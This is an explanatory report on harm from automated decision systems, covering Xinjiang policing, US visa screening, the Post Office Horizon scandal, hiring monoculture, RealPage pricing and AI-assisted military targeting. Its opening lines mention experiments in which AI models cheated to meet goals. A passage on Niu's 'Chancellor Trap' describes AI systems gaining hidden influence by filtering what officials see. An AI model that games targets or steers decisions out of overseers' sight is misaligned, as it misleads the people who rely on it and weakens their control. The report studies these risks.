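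The stakes in the experiments were small and cheating cost only the researchers money, so participants may have felt freer to cheat than an insurance manager would with a patient's care. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that institutions buy now may refuse more often. The goal-setting result also applies beyond AI, since a sales target can produce the same behaviour in human staff. But it closely fits the nH Predict allegations, if STAT's account of the target is accurate.

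### Choosing whom to detain in Xinjiang

A government can use the same methods against political or religious groups. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, analysed the code of a phone app that connects officers to the platform. From this and other evidence, the system works roughly as follows:

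1. Police and local officials collect information on residents at checkpoints, through cameras and phone searches, and on home visits. It ranges from blood type to electricity use.
2. The platform searches this information for behaviour that the authorities treat as suspicious. Examples include using "too much" electricity, avoiding the front door, driving a car registered to someone else and having any of 51 network tools, WhatsApp among them, on a phone.
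3. The app sends a nearby officer to investigate the person and record the findings.
4. Officials decide what happens next, which can be release, closer surveillance, prison or a detention camp.

Many of the conditions Human Rights Watch found were simple rules that a clerk could have applied to a single file, but the platform made it possible to apply them to millions of people at once.

The *China Cables*, leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Many of those sent to the camps had probably done nothing illegal. Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked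 list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang, and found that only about 10% were held for reasons connected with terrorism or extremism. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission and being "generally untrustworthy".

The Chinese government has called the leaked documents fabrications. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism, and said in December 2019 that all trainees had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

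In a fraud check, a better model can reduce the share of false positives. The idea of a false positive hardly applies in Xinjiang, because the authorities counted prayer and private communication as threats in themselves. A more accurate platform would have found more people who pray. Human Rights Watch found that the platform's rules were crude, but a more sophisticated version would probably have been worse for Uyghurs.

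Automation mainly added scale. Earlier police states also kept files on a great many people, but they needed informants and clerks to search them. The government still hired large numbers of officers and sent officials to stay in people's homes. Without them, the platform would have had little data and nobody to act on its lists. The platform also meant that an officer who knew a neighbour was harmless had to explain why he had cleared a name on an official list, so it was safer for him to let the detention go ahead.

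### Foreign students in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had revoked perhaps 300 visas or more. The government argued that a visa is a privilege it may withdraw from people who support terrorism or disrupt universities.

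It is unclear how much of the selection AI did. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit by university teachers' associations that went to trial in July 2025. A senior immigration official testified that his team had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them named by Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. Human analysts then worked slowly through the list and wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of the people on it. One of these people was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student whom masked agents arrested on a street in Massachusetts. She had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza.

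A separate operation that spring used a plain database search. Immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database, found about 6,400 matches, and then ended the student records of thousands of people. Some had only a minor traffic offence or a dismissed charge. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and the government restored the records in late April. Officials said a team of 10 to 20 people had done the work. A team that size could not have checked 1.3 million students by hand, so this case shows what automation adds more clearly than the reported AI programme does, though the technology was much older.

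In September 2025 the trial judge, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the free speech rights of non-citizens lawfully in the country by targeting them for their political views. Foreign academics had testified that after the arrests they stopped attending protests, signing public letters or travelling abroad. They could not know whether software was scanning their posts, and the announcement alone made some of them stop writing.

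## Why do the failures stay hidden for years, and who answers for them?

In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon contains no AI, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof of theft, so its output determined what happened to people as much as a risk score could.

Self-employed subpostmasters ran most Post Office branches under contract. The Horizon software sometimes showed that a branch should have more money than it did, and the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, found that courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). About 236 of them went to prison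 (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*). Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them.

### From a software fault to a theft conviction

A typical case went like this:

1. Horizon recorded a transaction wrongly. One fault froze the screen while staff were entering a cash delivery, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same cash again. If Horizon recorded a delivery of £8,000 four times, the branch would seem to be £24,000 short.
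2. At the end of the accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and found less than Horizon showed. To go on trading, he or she had to accept Horizon's figure.
3. Subpostmasters who could afford it paid the difference themselves. Others signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash, hoping the error would correct itself. Signing them was a crime, false accounting.
4. The Post Office sent auditors, suspended the subpostmaster and opened an investigation.
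5. In England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute by itself, and it usually did. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that it would drop the charge of theft.

After a guilty plea, no court had to examine Horizon. The Post Office could then count the conviction as further evidence that the system worked, much as the Dutch benefits office could count a missing receipt as evidence that its model had found a suspicious parent. The Post Office was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, so in most cases no independent lawyer had to ask whether any money was missing.

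### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament drop this requirement. Since 2000, courts have presumed, in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right" unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was not.

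That is a sensible rule for a device that anyone can test against a known sample. The lawyer Stephen Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission generalised from breath-testing machines. Horizon was a network of thousands of branches, and subpostmasters had to produce evidence of a fault from records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to trace an error.

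The presumption probably mattered less than the Post Office's failure to disclose the information it held. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster accused of stealing £74,000, challenged Horizon at her 2010 trial with her own expert, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her without hearing about faults that Fujitsu already knew of, and she went to prison while pregnant. The old rule might not have saved her either, because it allowed a witness familiar with the computer to vouch for it, and Fujitsu could have supplied one.

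The presumption still does harm because prosecutors need not address reliability until the defendant has found a problem. Reform has been slow. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) contained proposals that the ministry had requested, but the ministry did not call for evidence on the subject until January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the court rules. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's reply that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

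In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes*. It approved a draft only for consultation. The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, which the committee made in June, do not amend the part on hearsay, where the change would belong.

The committee's worry is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now involves text messages or phone records. The ministry has suggested a distinction that would address most of that worry. A new rule would cover evidence that software generates, such as an accounting shortfall or a fraud flag, but not messages and photographs that a device only stores.

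AI makes the question more pressing. The *Probable Futures submission in response to Call for Evidence*, by a group of academics, points out that police already use systems that output probabilities, for example to identify suspects. Proof that such a system was "operating correctly" would be weak evidence that its result was right, since a face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still pick the wrong person.

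### How the faults came to light

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later hired Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic accountants, to examine Horizon. The Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015, around the time the Post Office's chief lawyer sent the magazine a threatening letter, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

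More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, then sued. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money fighting the case. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal costs.

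The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Other cases moved slowly until a television drama caused public anger in January 2024, and that May Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions. Ministers accepted that the law might also clear some people who had stolen, because no one could still identify them from Horizon's records.

The law left some people out. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and was still reviewing those cases slowly in July (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*). Others have convictions based on Capture, a floppy-disk program that some branches used before Horizon. In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office had first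 said it had no information about Capture and was now opposing the first appeal. In June an advisory group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

### Why it took twenty years

A fault in a large system can be common across the institution but rare for each person it affects. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, and each month a fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 branches. That makes 60 false shortfalls a year, and only the head office and the supplier can see all of them. A subpostmaster who stays for ten years has about a 6% chance of seeing one (120 months × 1/2,000). Someone who does see one will naturally suspect a counting mistake or a dishonest assistant before a fault in a national computer system.

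Many subpostmasters testified that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. Some of those staff may have believed it, but people who thought they were alone still paid up or pleaded guilty. Settlements also isolated victims. Martin Griffiths took his own life in 2013 after the Post Office falsely accused him of stealing £100,000. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* describes evidence that the Post Office then paid his widow £140,000 in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement. Police could not tell victims until late 2025 that nobody would enforce such agreements. Unpublished tribunal decisions similarly isolated Robodebt's victims.

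Subpostmasters also had no way to inspect the system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the subpostmasters' lawyers did not see it until the group lawsuit. A defendant needed only that log and a full record of what had happened to the branch's own accounts, not the source code, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply to Horizon. Companies and governments often do have good reasons for secrecy. UnitedHealth's competitors could copy the code of nH Predict, and the Dutch state feared that fraudsters would learn to evade SyRI.

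The people closest to the errors could not act on their doubts. A subpostmaster who refused to accept Horizon's figure could not go on trading, and a helpline worker had no power to overrule it. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could consult other records and were allowed to disagree with the score.

Knowledge and authority were also in different organisations, since Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon had bugs but Post Office executives decided whom to prosecute. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The government owned the Post Office but treated it as an arm's-length body, so ministers could say that its decisions in court were its own. Mark Bovens, discussed earlier, describes this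 as the problem of "many hands", meaning that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for all of it. The two departments behind Robodebt had the same problem on a smaller scale.

People can still be at fault when responsibility is divided. Williams concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system was capable of error, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

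### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it. That person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, she argued, public accounts dwelt on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the design of the systems that had confused them.

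Horizon fits the idea well in some ways. Subpostmasters could not see or correct what happened inside the system, yet they were held responsible for every figure it produced. While courts blamed them, Horizon's reputation survived, and the Post Office collected money for losses that never occurred.

The Post Office case differs from the accidents Elish describes. The pilots and plant operators in those accidents made mistakes during real emergencies, so the dispute was about how to share the blame. Many subpostmasters had made no mistake, and the software had reported losses that never happened.

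Elish's idea explains why suspicion first fell on the subpostmaster, the only person in the branch with access to both the cash and the terminal, but not why the Post Office kept up its defence for years after journalists, its own investigators and hundreds of claimants had offered another explanation. Senior people chose to keep it up, as Robodebt's officials did. The idea may be more useful where managers are acting in good faith, and there it supports Green's warning about employees who approve a system's output.

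### Who has answered for Horizon so far

Nobody had been charged over the Horizon prosecutions by the end of November 2026. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe) reports that police were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Police are investigating perjury and perverting the course of justice, and *More criminal suspects in Horizon scandal as police request funding* (Alderson-Blench) reports that they are also considering corporate manslaughter. Earlier in 2026, they aimed to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, nearly two decades after the first press reports about the scandal.

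Some of the delay is unavoidable. The police have about eight million documents to examine, and perjury requires proof of what a particular person knew when giving evidence, which is hard to establish when knowledge was spread across two organisations. The police have also been short of money. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal inquiry 'could face delay without extra funding'* reports that in May 2026 the police said they needed up to £19.3 million for the year, and that the Home Office had allocated £2.8 million. The Home Office later added £8.5 million. By comparison, the Post Office has paid a single law firm £86 million. The Post Office's former chief lawyer, Jane MacLeod, faces a disciplinary tribunal, but for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry, not for anything she did during the scandal.

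The inquiry has published only the first volume of its final report, which came out in July 2025 and covers the harm to victims and the compensation schemes. A later volume will address blame, and Williams said in July 2026 that it was still some months away.

About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. The schemes had paid more than £1 billion by June 2025, and the government had set aside about £2 billion. Williams criticised the Post Office and its advisers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to claims. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the Post Office's own approach was more to blame than its lawyers. The money comes from taxpayers, as it did for Robodebt, so the people who made the decisions have borne very little of the cost.

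### Do digital governments hide their failures?

Horizon and Robodebt are known because somebody eventually exposed them, so they cannot show how many similar failures remain hidden. Xuechen Niu (2026) tries to answer that question in *The Chancellor Trap* with data from several countries. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor made the final decision but chancellors and secretaries chose which documents reached him and drafted his replies. Niu argues that AI systems which search records, summarise them and draft recommendations can acquire the same kind of power even when a human official still signs the decision. An administration that uses such systems may also handle complaints internally, so fewer failures become public even if just as many occur.

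Niu tested this on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using published reports of AI failures collected in the AI Incident Database. A United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how digital each government was. Niu compared each country with itself over time, using the previous year's index and allowing for a general trend.

| What the test tried to predict | Estimated effect of the index (standard error) | Observations |
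|---|---|---|
| Whether the database recorded any incident that year | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| The same, with a different statistical model | −6.337 (3.190) | 48, from 6 countries |
| Rate of incidents per million people (logged) | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |

In the first estimate, a country whose index rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have any incident in the database the following year. This estimate is weak (significant only at the 10% level), and the second model drops four countries because their record never changed. The index had no clear relation to the rate of incidents.

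A government that makes fewer mistakes would produce the same pattern. Better digital services may go with better staff and testing, and therefore with fewer failures to report. Niu accepts that the data are not enough to tell which of the two explanations is correct, and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe".

Niu supports the explanation of hidden failure with Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which both happened in highly digital states and went on for years. But these cases are famous because they became public, and Robodebt continued long after newspapers had reported its false debts.

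Another problem is that the incident database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies. A government's online tax forms seem unlikely to keep a car maker's accident out of the news, so the result is only slight evidence for Niu's claim, though the claim remains plausible.

Any such count may also miss failures that were recorded as something else. Horizon's failures entered the official statistics as thefts, so a researcher counting software failures from public records in 2008 would have found about as many as the Post Office admitted to. To tell whether an administration is safe or its failures are just hidden, somebody independent would have to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, just as an agency must do to judge its own reviewers.

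## What happens when many institutions rely on the same system?

Horizon had a single operator, but thousands of branches depended on it, so one fault could harm people all over the country. The same can happen when separate institutions buy from one supplier. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many institutions rely on the same or very similar systems, so their errors coincide. Most of the research concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

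### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about 3 of every 10,000 suitable applicants (0.2⁵ = 0.032%). If they share one tool and make the same mistakes, all five will reject 2,000 of every 10,000.

If 10,000 people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, applicants receive one wrongful rejection on average whether the employers use separate tools or share one. With a shared tool, however, the same 2,000 people are wrongly rejected by all five employers and the other 8,000 by none. Examining a single employer would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is 20% in both cases.

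Real institutions usually fall somewhere in between. Let e be the error rate, n the number of employers and c the chance that all of them make the same decision because they share a tool or something like it. Otherwise they decide independently. Then c is also the correlation between any two employers' errors, and

share of suitable applicants whom everyone rejects = c·e + (1 − c)·eⁿ

| Correlation between errors (c) | Suitable applicants whom all five reject |
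|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032% |
| 0.1 | 2.03% |
| 0.5 | 10.02% |
| 1 | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes total exclusion more than 60 times as common.

### Evidence from one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics trained its models on the game results of each client's current employees, and 42 of the models served more than one company. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections, because each position drew about 2,400 applications and few employers could read them all.

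If ten models each turned away 41.8% of people independently, they would all turn away the same person in about 0.016% of cases. Among people who actually applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. To check whether some of them had chosen jobs that did not suit them, the researchers ran every applicant through every model, and found that each would have received at least one recommendation. An applicant would still need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

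These results come from a minority of applicants, since most people in the data applied only once, but they differ markedly from those in ordinary hiring. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

### Can a more accurate tool leave everyone worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that employers do not always hire better people on average when they all switch to a more accurate tool. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

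The illustration below uses one of their ranking models, in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Each firm's staff put the top two in the right order 66.7% of the time, and the algorithm does so 68.5% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
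|---|---|---|
| Own staff | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 1.236, although both would have got 1.242 if they had both kept using their own staff. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her. When the firms use separate rankings, the second firm may still notice her, so she goes unhired in 11.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% when they share a ranking.

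The loss is about 0.5%, and in this example it arises only if the algorithm's figure is between roughly 68% and 69%. Above that range, sharing the algorithm is better for both firms, and below it, the firms would not both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where the values are 0.551 and 0.552. The effect disappears under some other assumptions.

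In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that any number of firms together get at least half the value that the best choice of rankings would give them. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than wrongly. Kleinberg and his coauthors find this result reassuring. Losing half would be a disaster, but that is the worst case, and the losses in the worked examples are much smaller. Sharing a ranking system probably has little effect on the overall quality of hiring, so it matters more who is harmed by the mistakes.

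### When does exclusion become a wrong?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that scale can turn a harmless bad decision into a moral wrong. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he has no duty to applicants to pursue his own interests well. Unless he discriminates against a protected group or breaks a promise, he does not wrong the people he ignores, who can apply elsewhere.

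If most employers use a tool with the same quirk, applicants rejected because of it will be shut out of most jobs. Exclusion from most jobs or loans is a serious harm, and Creel and Hellman hold that it needs a justification. There is none when the tool rejects people because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Even an accurate tool may not justify the exclusion, since accuracy shows only that the tool serves the employers.

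One remedy is to make decisions less uniform across institutions. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Alice and the other wrongly rejects Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random for each application, neither Alice nor Juan is likely to be rejected everywhere.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture excludes more people. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten people end up without one, whichever system ranks them. A candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, even if both rank candidates identically, because the first firm has already hired its favourite. The five employers in the example above can shut out 2,000 people only because each applies a fixed pass mark rather than filling a fixed number of jobs.

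This is a good reply for one round of hiring, but it is less convincing over a working life. A shared tool that underrates a capable person this year will probably do so again next year, while separate tools would spread such errors across more people. The reply also applies less well to lending, since banks can refuse everyone below a certain score.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

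Creel and Hellman also warned that buying from different vendors might not help if the vendors train on the same data. This can be tested with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

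The researchers also had 20 models rate real CVs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. Some of the rejected applicants may have had CVs that were poor by any firm's standards, however. When each firm could make only one hire, the applicants who found jobs got positions they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Using a single model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send only a few applications. The firms did worse with a single model, and did best when each used one of the latest models.

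Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge how excess agreement between models is measured, even though Garg worked on both papers. Models can fail the same question because it is hard, just as two students can fail the hardest exam question without copying from each other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they could judge difficulty only by which questions the models got wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished, because the method attributed every weakness the models shared to the difficulty of the questions. Among 451 mostly open models, some clustering by developer and model family remained.

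If every model misreads an unusual career, the applicant is shut out whether the cause is a difficult CV or similar models. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because switching vendors will not help with a CV that is hard for every model.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) identifies post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, as a likely cause of applicants being rejected everywhere. In its simulated hiring, this happened to 5.6% of applicants with raw models and 17.3% with post-trained ones. Post-training also made the models better at choosing qualified people, so part of the increase came from models agreeing on who was weakest.

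Errors are even more correlated between copies of the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between AI agents running on the same model. By the usual formula, ten such agents provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents trading together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2%. An institution therefore gains very little by having copies of a model check each other's decisions.

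### Mobley v. Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the company in 2023, saying that its screening system had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. He and the applicants who later joined him claim that Workday's tools screen out people because of race, age, sex or disability. They need to prove only that the tools put these groups at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

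US discrimination law mainly targets employers, so the case depends on whether a supplier can count as one. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be treated as an employer, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The theory is that Workday acts as an agent of its customers when its software does part of their recruiters' work by screening applicants, so it can share their liability. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

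In June 2026 she also let people who had applied for jobs in other states proceed with claims under California law. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California.

The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of everyone the tools screened. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In its filings of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject.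 It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages.

Workday argues that employers can share a supplier without using the same tools. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and report rejection or silence from both groups. If those counts are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the tools at issue, and Workday's total of 11,500 customers greatly overstates the extent of the monoculture. But applicants cannot see which employers scored them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

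No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear arguments on whether the plaintiffs can continue as a group.

### RealPage: shared data instead of shared error

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the harm it is accused of causing does not depend on the software making mistakes. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the suit. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes the allegation that the software collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to advise all of them.

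Suppose two neighbouring buildings both charge $1,500 a month in rent. A landlord who raises the rent to $1,600 alone will lose tenants to the other. If both follow advice based on each other's private figures, they can raise rents together without losing tenants. Tenants then pay more because of the advice, even if it is accurate. The department argues that it needs no evidence of a secret meeting, since the landlords opted into collusion by using the tool.

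In May 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage that requires the company to stop using confidential data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that the company had not responded to a request for comment. The government told the court that the deal fully resolves its concerns, but *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) mentions criticism from a group that wants tougher enforcement. North Carolina is pursuing its own case, alleging that landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

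Renters also sued over the use of the software by dozens of landlords. In October a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Federal appeals courts still disagree on when shared pricing software breaks antitrust law.

The remedy is simpler than in hiring, because a court can forbid a particular flow of data and let landlords keep their software. That may not be enough, since Jo and colleagues point out that firms that separately adopt similar pricing algorithms may unintentionally keep prices high.

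### Is one system easier to repair than thousands of people?

Hedden and Raghavan think one clear advantage of monoculture is that it may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results depend directly on a single ranking. With many systems or recruiters, it is hard to say which one caused a pattern.

The pymetrics study supports the view that a shared system can be easier to examine and correct than many separate recruiters. The researchers could examine decisions at 156 employers at once and rerun every applicant through every model, which nobody can do with recruiters. About 11% of the positions they could test put Black applicants at a disadvantage large enough to draw scrutiny under US guidelines. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Correcting those models would improve decisions at many companies without retraining their recruiters.

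But the vendor's own researchers had missed this because they compared overall recommendation rates, which were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual test. The problem appeared only when outsiders looked at each position separately, which they could do because pymetrics gave them the data and had no veto over the results. A bad update to a shared system also spreads as quickly as a good one.

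Existing rules mostly do not address cases where many employers reject the same applicants. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring algorithms, but an audit of one tool at one employer would find the same 20% error rate whether or not four other employers were rejecting the same people. To detect this, an auditor would have to track applicants across employers, and usually only the vendor has the records to do that.

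## What happens when armed forces choose targets with software?

Armed forces keep records of their targeting software secret, so most of what the public knows about it comes from official briefings, anonymous officials and investigations of strikes that went wrong. The two cases that have drawn the most attention are the American use of a system called Maven in the 2026 war on Iran and the reported Israeli use of one called Lavender in Gaza.

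### What the software does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon AI programme called Project Maven. It has four main functions:

1. It combines data. Maven merges more than 150 different inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They include satellite images, radar and reports from human sources.
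2. It suggests possible targets. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for this purpose.
3. It helps staff rank the targets and compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.
4. It prepares the strike. Staff plan the attack by clicking and dragging in the same program.

The military calls the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". Officially, people control all the important steps. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists study the site, planners match weapons to it, lawyers review it, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* also quotes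 him as saying that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

By this description Maven only advises, which is the lowest degree of embedding. In practice a ranked list with the attack already planned probably works more like a default, because an officer who accepts an entry has little left to do, while one who doubts it has to go back to the underlying intelligence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which a human check does help. A system marks an unarmed man as a threat, and an operator sees on video that he has no weapon. The operator can correct the mistake because the video shows the man's current state.

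### One target every 86 seconds

The war began on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds (US Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). If one person had spent an hour reviewing each target that day, the reviews would have kept about 42 people working around the clock.

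The table extends the calculation to the 5,500 targets that Cooper announced on 11 March and the 13,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April. All the totals are minimums, and the hour of review is an assumption.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Reviewers needed at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 42 |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | 3.1 minutes | 19 |
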